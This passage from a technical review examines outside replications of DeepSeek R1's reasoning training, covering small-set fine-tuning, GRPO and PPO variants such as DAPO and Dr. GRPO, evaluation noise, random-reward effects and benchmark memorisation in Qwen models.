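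Both groups proposed that the model had learned to reason during pretraining and that the examples only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) says the s1 result reveals this, although Muennighoff and colleagues had offered it as a hypothesis. The best support comes from a control experiment in *LIMO*. Ye and colleagues used the same 817 examples to fine-tune Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture and size as the model in their main experiment but had seen less and poorer mathematical text and code in pretraining. It reached only 10.0% on AIME, so the effect of the examples evidently depends on what the model already knows.

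### Small sets against large ones

A few examples achieve a lot, but more could still help. The table lists 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models that different teams fine-tuned on reasoning examples.

| Project | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 44.5% |
| s1, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | not reported |
| Bespoke Labs | 17,000 | 63.3% | not reported |
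| Light-R1 | 79,000 | 73.0% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6% | not reported |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% | not reported |

About a thousand examples produced roughly two-thirds of the improvement on AIME 2024 that DeepSeek got from 800,000. The remaining 15 points are only four or five problems, but LIMO also scored 20 points below Light-R1 on AIME 2025. The two datasets larger than Light-R1's 79,000 examples did not raise the AIME score further, but they also cover other subjects, while Light-R1 covers only mathematics.

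These teams used different teachers and tests, so their results are only roughly comparable. Guha and colleagues removed most of those differences by training one model on increasingly large samples from the same pipeline. The model's scores rose steadily as the sample grew from 316 to 31,600 examples, and Guha and colleagues expected further gains from more data.

The two experiments that seem to show the opposite are weaker evidence. Muennighoff and colleagues scored 53.3% on AIME 2024 when they trained on all 59,000 of their examples, compared with 50.0% for their chosen 1,000. By their confidence interval, the larger set could be anything from 13 points worse to 20 points better. In *LIMO*, a model trained on 817 examples scored 94.8% on MATH-500, compared with 80.6% for one trained on the 114,000 examples of an early OpenThoughts dataset. But Hugging Face had measured 89.6% for a 7-billion-parameter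 model trained on the same OpenThoughts data. The comparison model in *LIMO* had 32 billion parameters and should not have done worse, so Ye and colleagues probably didn't train or test it well.

The small counts also don't reflect the work of selecting the examples. A model trained on a thousand examples picked at random from the s1 collection scored 36.7% on AIME, 13 points less than the model trained on the selected thousand. To make their selections, Muennighoff and colleagues had to generate solutions to all 59,000 questions, and Ye and colleagues had to run strong reasoning models on a large pool of problems.

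### What imitation leaves untested

These projects showed that a model can learn long reasoning, including the habit of correcting itself, by imitating another model's solutions. After training on 817 examples, the LIMO model would write "Wait, no" in the middle of a calculation and check a conversion from minutes to hours. Self-correction is therefore not evidence that a model was trained with RL.

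The same finding limits what the projects can establish about R1. Their students learned from finished reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, which DeepSeek and Alibaba had trained with RL. A student copies the text it is given, so it would learn just as much from R1's solutions if DeepSeek had obtained R1's abilities another way, including by copying OpenAI. Open R1's success with its first step therefore confirms DeepSeek's account of distillation but is not evidence for or against its account of R1-Zero.

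A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher, as OlympicCoder did on olympiad programming, and Guha and colleagues leave open whether this would happen more widely with enough data. But the first teacher has to come from some other method, and to find out whether RL on a base model could produce one, researchers had to run that training themselves. This was the second step of Hugging Face's plan.

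## Replications of the reinforcement learning itself

Outside groups began repeating DeepSeek's RL within days of R1's release, but they had different criteria for reproducing R1-Zero. Some looked for accuracy to rise when a model was rewarded only for correct answers, or for its answers to grow longer during training. Others looked for reflection, in which the model stops to check a result, and a few tried to match DeepSeek's scores. Nearly all the replications found higher accuracy and longer answers. It was harder to show that RL had produced reflection, because many base models already did some of it before training.

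The starting model also affects whether an RL run can test DeepSeek's claim that a model can learn long reasoning without worked examples. A run that starts from a base model can test this, but one that starts from a DeepSeek distilled model can't, because that model has already learned to write long chains of thought by imitation.

### Number puzzles

One of the earliest attempts, *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), was online by 24 January, four days after R1. It applied RL to small Qwen2.5 base models on two tasks, multiplication and countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 4 × 7 + 25 to make 53). According to the project's page, a base model with 3 billion parameters learned to search for solutions and verify them "all on its own", and anyone could see this happen for less than $30.

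Countdown suits this kind of training unusually well because trial and error is the natural strategy, each attempt takes one line, and the model can check its arithmetic before answering. The experiment showed the basic effect at little cost, but it provides little evidence about whether the same training would make a model good at mathematics.

### Ten base models

TinyZero and most other early replications used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, so it was unclear how much their results depended on that family. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models, including some from Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with harder problems for stronger models. In each round of GRPO, the model wrote eight answers of up to 8,192 tokens to each of 1,024 questions. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

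Zeng and colleagues checked whether the models' reasoning had changed by using GPT-4o to identify where the models verified a result, backtracked, set subgoals or worked through cases in their answers to olympiad problems. The table shows six of the ten models. The AIME scores are averages over 32 answers to each problem.

| Base model | MATH-500, before and after | AIME 2024, before and after | Verifying results |
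|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 4.2% → 15.8% | 0.0% → 0.2% | Rare throughout |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 13.6% → 23.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% | Three to four times as common |
| DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 19.4% → 39.6% | 0.0% → 0.6% | Three to four times as common |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 43.6% → 70.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% | From almost never to about half of answers |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 64.6% → 78.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% | Common from the start |
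| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 68.6% → 82.4% | 4.5% → 27.2% | Common from the start |

All ten models became more accurate, and nine gave longer answers. But longer answers did not always contain more reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model often hit the length limit, and Zeng and colleagues found incoherent text in several languages in its answers. The larger Qwen models wrote more but did not check their work noticeably more often. Mistral Small is the best evidence that RL can make reflection common in a model that rarely reflected before.

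In DeepSeek-Math's answers, words such as "wait" and "recheck" stayed rare throughout training, while GPT-4o found more and more verification. DeepSeek-Math would recalculate an intermediate result without announcing it, so counting those words would have missed some of the verification. DeepSeek's own evidence for reflection in R1-Zero was a word count, which can evidently overstate or understate how much reflection occurs.

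In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, on 500 MATH questions. They found that it already wrote "Aha!" and "wait" before any RL. In one answer it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking" and started again. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. RL therefore seems to have made an existing behavior much more frequent, which is less than DeepSeek's account of the "aha moment" suggests.

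Zeng and colleagues also challenged the earlier finding by Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek that RL makes correct answers more frequent without raising pass@k. When they let Mistral Small make up to 128 attempts at each competition problem, the trained model stayed between 13 and 30 points ahead of the base model. They concluded that RL had improved the model's underlying ability. Part of the gap may instead arise because base models often fail to follow instructions or to stop writing, which lowers their score however many attempts they get. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, had started from a model that SFT had already taught to answer questions properly.

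Several of Zeng and colleagues' results concern choices that DeepSeek's preprint had mentioned briefly or not at all:

- A penalty for answers in the wrong format made Llama's training collapse, because the model lost reward for correct solutions that it had not put in a box. Even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which followed the format from the start, got worse later on.
- On hard problems, the small Mistral model almost never earned a reward, and its answers grew longer without improving. On easy problems, the Qwen model's answers grew shorter and its accuracy fell.
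- With one or four answers per question, training was unstable. With 32 it reached about six points more than with eight.
- Ordinary SFT before RL did harm. Mistral Small averaged 49.6% over six tests when RL started from the base model, 44.6% after 20 steps of SFT on a general dataset, and 34.0% after 4,000 steps.

The last result is consistent with DeepSeek's use of cold-start examples for R1. Those examples contained long chains of thought, while the general dataset consisted of ordinary replies. Short mathematical solutions also held the model back in a second experiment.

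### PPO without a drift penalty

SimpleRL-Zoo's best model was still far from DeepSeek's level. Hardly any outside group could train a 671-billion-parameter model, but DeepSeek had also applied RL to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and reported a score of 47.0% on AIME 2024, which became the usual target. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached 48.1% from the same base model and published their code, data, settings and weights.

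Hu and colleagues used PPO instead of GRPO. They set λ to 1, the value at which DeepSeek had found PPO nearly as good as GRPO. With λ at 0.95, rewards rose slowly and answer length fluctuated. They gave no reward for format, because the base model usually followed the template and soon learned to do so reliably. They also left out the penalty for drifting from a reference model. In their tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, training without this penalty gave the best scores and the steadiest growth in length.

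Their data had about 129,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. They excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions, and used a language model to remove problems that it always failed or nearly always solved. After 1,100 training steps, they selected about 13,000 problems that the model had solved in fewer than four of 64 attempts, and trained on those for 100 more steps. The number of problems seems to have mattered, since a run on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set levelled off early while a run on 57,000 problems kept improving.

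| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.0% | 0.2% | 31.0% | 12.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 1.5 billion | 3.5% | 1.0% | 58.0% | 16.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7 billion | 17.9% | 15.6% | 81.4% | 36.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32 billion | 48.1% | 36.0% | 92.2% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek's run, 32 billion | 47.0% | not reported | 91.6% | 55.0% |

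The largest model's leads over DeepSeek's are all too small to be meaningful, but matching DeepSeek's model on three tests after training with a different algorithm is a real replication. The two smallest models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA Diamond, so they must often have failed to give a usable choice. The largest model also improved outside mathematics, scoring 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 55.1% for the base model and 69.2% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

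Hu and colleagues say they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but they may have generated nearly twice as many answers. They generated 8,192 answers for every step, or about 9.8 million in all. DeepSeek made 16 updates from each round of 8,192 answers when it trained R1-Zero. If it did the same for the smaller model, its 10,000 steps used about 5 million answers.

The evidence for reflection is weaker than the evidence for improved scores. Hu and colleagues found that correct answers containing words such as "wait" or "however" were longer than the average answer, and took this as a sign that reflection uses extra thinking time. But a longer text is more likely to contain any given word. Rewards, overall length and the length of these answers all jumped around step 680, and Hu and colleagues found more pronounced reflection in the answers they read from after the jump. They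 did not establish what caused the jump.

### Runs that started from distilled models

RL takes much less compute when the model can already reason at length. Luo, Tan and colleagues at Berkeley estimated that repeating DeepSeek's procedure directly would take at least 70,000 hours on A100 chips, even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They built DeepScaleR, released in February 2025, by starting from DeepSeek's distilled model of that size and training it for 3,800 hours, which cost about $4,500.

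Most of the compute in RL goes to generating answers, so Luo and colleagues began with a short length limit and raised it during training. *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the model's documentation, reports that with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 22.9% to 33% in 1,040 steps on eight chips. They then moved to 32 chips and a limit of 16,000 tokens, and accuracy reached 43% by step 1,520. The last stage allowed 24,000 tokens. The training set had about 40,000 competition problems, and the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they kept a penalty for drift.

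The final model scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, up from 28.8% for the distilled model it started from, and 87.8% on MATH-500, up from 82.8%. Luo and colleagues reported that its AIME score surpassed o1-preview's, which they listed as 40.0%. OpenAI's own figure was 44.6%, so the two models were roughly level on AIME. That is still remarkable for a model this small, though these math benchmarks don't measure the wider range of tasks o1-preview could do.

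The Chinese company Skywork AI did the same with larger models. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek's distilled models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The training data had 110,000 mathematical and 14,000 programming problems. RL raised average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from 43.6% to 57.5% for the smaller model and from 57.8% to 72.8% for the larger. The larger model beat R1 on both AIME exams and did about as well on LiveCodeBench.

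He and colleagues focused particularly on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy collapses, the model writes nearly the same answer every time, so GRPO has no meaningfully different answers to compare. They found that preventing an early collapse was critical for good test results, and they describe a control that adapts to the model's entropy during training.

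DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1 published scores that confirm DeepSeek's claim that RL further improves its distilled models. Skywork's larger model also reached R1's level in mathematics with about a twentieth as many parameters as R1. But both projects started with models trained on DeepSeek's samples, so neither shows that outsiders could have produced such a model without R1.

### Two biases in GRPO

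Groups that worked from a base model had to rely on DeepSeek's published algorithm, and some of them found faults in it. Liu and colleagues identified two. Both are easiest to see in the version that Shao and colleagues had published in *DeepSeekMath*. Leaving out the drift penalty, training increases

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min( ρ_i,t A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) ]

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, Σ_t is the sum over those tokens, and ρ_i,t compares the new and old probability of a single token instead of the whole answer. The other symbols mean the same as in the formula for R1-Zero's training.

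To find out what the formula should look like, Liu and colleagues started from the actual aim, which is to raise the expected reward. The gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move, is

∇J = E[ Σ_t (r − b) ∇ log π_θ(o_t | q, o_<t) ]

where r is the answer's reward, o_t is the token at position t and o_<t is the text before it. The baseline b can be any number that doesn't depend on the token. Subtracting it leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, and rewarding every token equally can't make all of them more likely. If b is the group's average reward, each token in answer i gets the weight

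r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

and nothing else. (The average includes the answer's own reward, which shrinks all the weights by the same factor, 15/16 in a group of 16. A slightly larger learning rate makes up for it.) Neither the length of the answer nor the standard deviation appears, so dividing by either one changes what the model learns.

Dividing by length weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, and one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 10,000. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.00058 and each token of the long one gets −0.000058, so the update discourages the long answer's text only a tenth as strongly. On problems the model can't solve, training therefore tends to make wrong answers longer, even if the extra text is of no use. Among right answers, dividing by length favours the short ones.

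Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. If a share p of the answers are right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and the advantage of a right answer is

A = (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

If one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is √15, or about 3.87. If eight are right, each has an advantage of 1. Advantages are also large in magnitude on very easy questions, where a single wrong answer among 16 gets about −3.87.

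Not all of this difference is bias. Without the division, the lone right answer would have a weight of 0.94 and each of the eight would have 0.5, so a rare success would already count for more. The division roughly doubles the ratio between these weights. Summed over the whole group, the absolute weights on the hard question would be about a quarter of those on the evenly split one without the division, and are about half with it. A developer might reasonably want to emphasise hard questions, but it is less clear why very easy ones should get the same boost.

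Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using questions from MATH. At first, rewards and answer length rose together under both algorithms. When the rewards levelled off, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, and on the tests Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. The correction therefore saves computation and makes length a better guide to what a model has learned, though accuracy in this comparison was about the same.

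Liu and colleagues found the same length bias in implementations of PPO. They checked five widely used or recent open-source ones, including the one in Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all five divided the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's formula does not. Some of the growth in length that Hu and colleagues reported may therefore have come from this bias in the code.

It is less clear whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The objective in the R1 paper has no length term and uses the probability ratio of the whole answer. *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which adopts R1-Zero's method, gives the same formula. Taken literally, that formula would not penalise long wrong answers less per token. But it would be awkward to use, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 10,000 tokens becomes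 0.01% more likely, the answer becomes 2.7 times as likely. DeepSeek also reported that a narrow clipping range cut off the training signal from many tokens, which suggests that it computed the ratios token by token, as in *DeepSeekMath*. Only the training code could show whether it also divided by length.

With their corrected algorithm, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight A100 chips. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems, which looks close to the score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run, although small models' scores on this exam vary a great deal between attempts. Zeng and colleagues had trained the same base model and measured 40.0% on a single attempt but an average of 24.0% over 32 attempts. The base model's own score also depends on the prompt. Before any RL, it scored 69.0% on MATH-500 when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question,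 and 0.0% when they added DeepSeek's template. A training run that starts with an unsuitable template can therefore show a large gain while mostly restoring what the model could already do.

### DAPO's four changes

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to repeat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run with ordinary GRPO, but their model reached only 30% on AIME 2024. They looked for the causes of the low score, made four changes, and published the resulting system in full, including code and data.

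The first change addresses the collapse in entropy that Skywork later studied. With the usual ε of 0.2, the clip doesn't restrict increases for a token with a probability of 0.9, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round. Clipping therefore holds back unusual continuations, such as a new approach to a problem, while common ones become nearly certain. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which makes little difference in one round but lets a token's probability grow almost twelvefold over ten rounds instead of sixfold. They kept the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push rare tokens towards zero.

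Yu and colleagues' second change, dynamic sampling, was to discard questions whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong, and to keep sampling until each batch was full of questions with mixed results. The model learns nothing from the discarded questions. As it improves, it gets more questions entirely right, so without dynamic sampling fewer questions contribute to each update and the updates become noisier. The change required more answers per batch, but the model needed fewer steps, so the whole run did not take noticeably longer.

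Third, Yu and colleagues reduced the length bias by dividing the sum for each group by the total number of tokens in its answers, so that every token in a group counts equally. They had noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which ordinary GRPO hardly discouraged. This correction is less complete than Dr. GRPO's, because a token still counts for less when its group contains a lot of text, and Yu and colleagues kept the division by the standard deviation.

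The fourth change is to the reward for answers that reach the length limit. Treating them all as wrong can punish sound reasoning that merely ran out of room. Yu and colleagues first ignored such answers during updates, which made training more stable. They then added a gradual penalty:

| Length of answer | Added to the reward |
|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 0 |
| 16,384 to 20,480 tokens | Falls steadily from 0 to −1 |
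| Over 20,480 tokens | −1 |

A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, earned 0.5.

Yu and colleagues added the changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 answers to each problem.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring answers that reach the limit | 36% |
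| + higher upper clip | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling (DAPO) | 50% |
| DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 47% |

The 20-point gain over ordinary GRPO is substantial, at six problems, but how much each change contributed is much less certain. Three of the five changes added less than one problem each, and each was tested only on top of the earlier ones. Dynamic sampling might have added less than eight points if it had come first. Yu and colleagues also warn that small differences in data or settings can grow during RL and lead to quite different results, so a gain of one or two points is weak evidence that a change helped.

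DAPO scored three points higher than DeepSeek's run, a difference of about one problem, so it matched DeepSeek but did not clearly beat it. It took about half as many steps. This comparison is more favourable to DAPO than to Open-Reasoner-Zero, because Yu and colleagues made 16 updates from each round of 8,192 answers, the same numbers that DeepSeek later gave for R1-Zero. The questions DAPO discarded also required computation, so the overall saving was somewhat less than half.

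The dataset has 17,000 problems, each with a whole number as its answer so that it is easy to check. For example, when the original answer was 11 − 2√6, a language model rewrote the question to say that the answer has the form k − m√n and ask for k + m + n, which is 19. This avoids the checking problem that Moonshot had solved with a learned judge.

Yu and colleagues also reported that their model hardly ever checked its work early in training and later began to reconsider its assumptions, but they support this with sample passages and give no count. Zeng and colleagues did count, and found that the same base model often verified results from the beginning. DAPO is therefore good evidence that outsiders could reproduce the gain in accuracy, but it does little to show that RL created the habit of reflection.

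### What the R1 paper had left out

Luo and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's exact recipe, settings and underlying systems were still unavailable, and Zhang and colleagues said the same of R1-Zero, R1 and the distilled models. After their first run fell 17 points short, Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted critical details, and noted that other groups had similar problems.

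DeepSeek's later publications make it possible to compare some of the replicators' solutions with its own.

| Setting | What replicators settled on | What DeepSeek later disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of the clip | 1.28 in DAPO | 11 in R1's first RL stage |
| Drift penalty | None in Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO or Dr. GRPO | A very small one, with the reference model replaced every 400 steps |
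| Length limit | Raised from about 8,000 to 24,000 tokens in DeepScaleR | Raised from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens for R1-Zero |
| Answers per question | 8 in SimpleRL-Zoo, 16 in DAPO, 64 in Open-Reasoner-Zero | 16 |

In the first three rows, the replicators changed their settings in the same direction as DeepSeek. A group that followed common practice in early 2025, with a clip of 1.2, a fixed reference model and one length limit, would have trained under tighter restrictions than DeepSeek did.

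The replicators also had to work out how hard the problems should be for a given model, what to do with unfinished answers, and how to keep questions whose answers all scored the same from wasting a batch. Above all, they had to assemble the problems themselves. DeepSeek's data may account for much of the 17-point shortfall, since Hu and colleagues closed the gap without DAPO's higher clip or dynamic sampling. They used more than seven times as many problems as Yu and colleagues and made only one update from each round of answers. The model had not changed since it wrote those answers, so the probability ratios were all 1 and the clip had no effect.

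These base-model runs all used models with at most 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1-Zero's size, although *Ring-Zero* (2026) later extended the approach to a trillion. At 32 billion parameters, two groups matched DeepSeek's score using public code and data, but they still scored well below R1-Zero's 77.9% on AIME 2024.

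## Did the gains hold up, and what does the training add?

Most replications reported their success on AIME 2024, an exam with 30 problems, and most started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Both choices made the results less certain than they looked. Small changes in how a team ran the exam could change a score by more than the gain the team reported, and some Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the training rewarded their answers at random. Researchers who accepted the gains still disagreed about whether RL had taught models to solve new problems or only to solve more reliably the ones they already solved occasionally.

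### Measuring the same model twice

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, gave nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters the same tests 20 times, changing only the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which sets how often a model picks less likely tokens, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five different computing clusters shifted its AIME score by up to 8 points, even though the researchers averaged over several seeds. Two evaluation programs produced identical scores for one model but scores of 22.2% and 17.7% for another.

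Much of the variation between seeds is ordinary sampling error. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points for a single run. If all 30 problems were equally hard for the model, that would be √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.3 points, but it nearly always solves some problems and never solves others. Averaging ten runs divides the standard deviation by √10, to about 1.5 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten. DeepSeek averaged 64 answers per problem, but Ye and colleagues used one for LIMO, as did Liu and colleagues for the model they trained with Dr. GRPO.

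Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models using the same set-up for all of them, with ten runs for each AIME exam and three for MATH-500. The table compares five RL-trained models with the models they were trained from.

| RL-trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% | 84.9% → 87.8% |
| Open-RS1, 1.5 billion | 28.7% → 28.9% | 22.3% → 21.3% | 84.9% → 85.1% |
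| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-Math 7 billion | 20.7% → 22.7% | 8.7% → 10.7% | 64.3% → 76.9% |
| Dr. GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math 7 billion | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% | 64.3% → 79.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7 billion | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% | 64.6% → 83.9% |

DeepScaleR's new score on AIME 2024 was six points below the 43.1% that Luo and colleagues had reported, but the model still beat its starting model by about eight points on both exams, more than three times the sampling error. Open-RS started from the same model. Its reported gains were 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain on any of them. The Dr. GRPO model's score dropped from 43.3% on one attempt to an average of 28.0%. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 15.7% on AIME 2025 almost exactly matched the score Hu and colleagues had published.

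Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that RL was prone to overfitting, because the RL-trained models did much worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, and that SFT on a stronger model's solutions generalised better. Their results only partly support this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 12 points lower on the newer exam before any RL, and DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained with SFT alone, scored 13 points lower. Most of the SFT models had also learned from R1, so their success depended on DeepSeek's earlier RL. The Dr. GRPO model is stronger evidence of overfitting, because it gained seven points on the 2024 exam and none on the 2025 exam.

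### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR's questions and replaced the usual reward with worse and worse ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. (The first author, Rulin Shao, is not the Zhihong Shao who led *DeepSeekMath*.)

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
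| The model's own most common answer among 64 | 27.1 |
| An answer they believed to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, correct rewards were clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Random and wrong rewards almost never helped Meta's Llama models or OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

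Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argued that most had measured the starting model badly. In several cases the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score in a proper test. Prabhu also co-wrote *A Sober Look*, which put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500, about 15 points above the starting score in *Spurious Rewards*. Measured from 64.3%, random rewards added 6.5 points, rewarding boxed answers lowered the score by one point, and rewarding correct answers added about 14.

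Shao and colleagues had themselves noticed that the model was very sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that one irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as random rewards did. So most of the gain from random rewards probably came from bringing out something that the standard prompt had suppressed.

Shao and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and in only 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing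 code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, which suggests that it was learning more than to write code more often.

Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so when rewards are random, an answer's expected advantage is zero whatever it contains, which alone would not push the model in any direction. But once a token's probability has moved outside the clipping range, clipping blocks updates that would take it further out and allows those that bring it back. Over many random rewards, this pulls each token's probability back towards its old value.

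The DAPO team had pointed out that the clip's upper limit restrains rare tokens but not ones that are already very likely. Clipping can therefore push the probability of likely tokens only upward, which strengthens the model's existing habits. For Qwen2.5-Math, these included writing code. When Shao and colleagues removed the clip, random rewards no longer helped consistently, and results varied by chance from run to run.

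This could hardly have contributed to R1's first RL stage, because DeepSeek set the clipping range so wide that a token with a probability above about 9% could never reach either limit.

### What Qwen had memorised

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation for Qwen's gains, that the model had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could complete the rest word for word.

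| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each question. This is hard to explain without memorization, particularly since the ability disappears on newer tests.

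To see what RL does without this help, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions at random, with chains of 5 or 10 operations on integers, fractions, squares and cubes. The answers were long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right, so they gave partial credit. If a is the model's answer and b the true one,

r = 1 − 0.5 min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 200.5 to a problem whose result is 200 earns about 0.75. With this reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model.

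Wu and colleagues took this as proof that contamination, rather than strength in mathematics, explained the gains from random rewards. Their memory test is convincing, but the second experiment is less decisive. Unlike MATH-500, random arithmetic leaves little room for choosing a better method, so random rewards might fail there even for a model that had memorised nothing. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which recall of old answers can't explain. But it stopped writing code when the same problems came with a different story.

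By late 2026, researchers had not agreed on why training on random rewards can improve a model's results. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers inside Qwen through which random rewards seem to activate memorised answers, but it counts every question the model got right only after training as memorised, which assumes part of the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), lists the clip, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations and calls the question open. Supporters of the starting-model explanation report gains in other model families and consider the clip's effect too small to matter.

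*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one with 5 billion tokens of further training. Both learned from the same stored answers and the same random rewards, but only one benefited. A lucky set of rewards therefore can't explain the difference, which must come from what each model had learned before.

A replication's high score on AIME 2024 or MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence of how much the model learned if that model is a Qwen. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO all started from the same Qwen2.5 base. Their agreement on AIME 2024 still shows that outsiders could repeat DeepSeek's result, because any memorised problems would have helped all three. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 36.0% on AIME 2025 and the gains Zeng and colleagues measured in Mistral Small are better evidence of learning. The version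 of *Spurious Rewards* for the machine-learning conference ICML recommends testing several model families and including a control run with random rewards.

### One attempt or many

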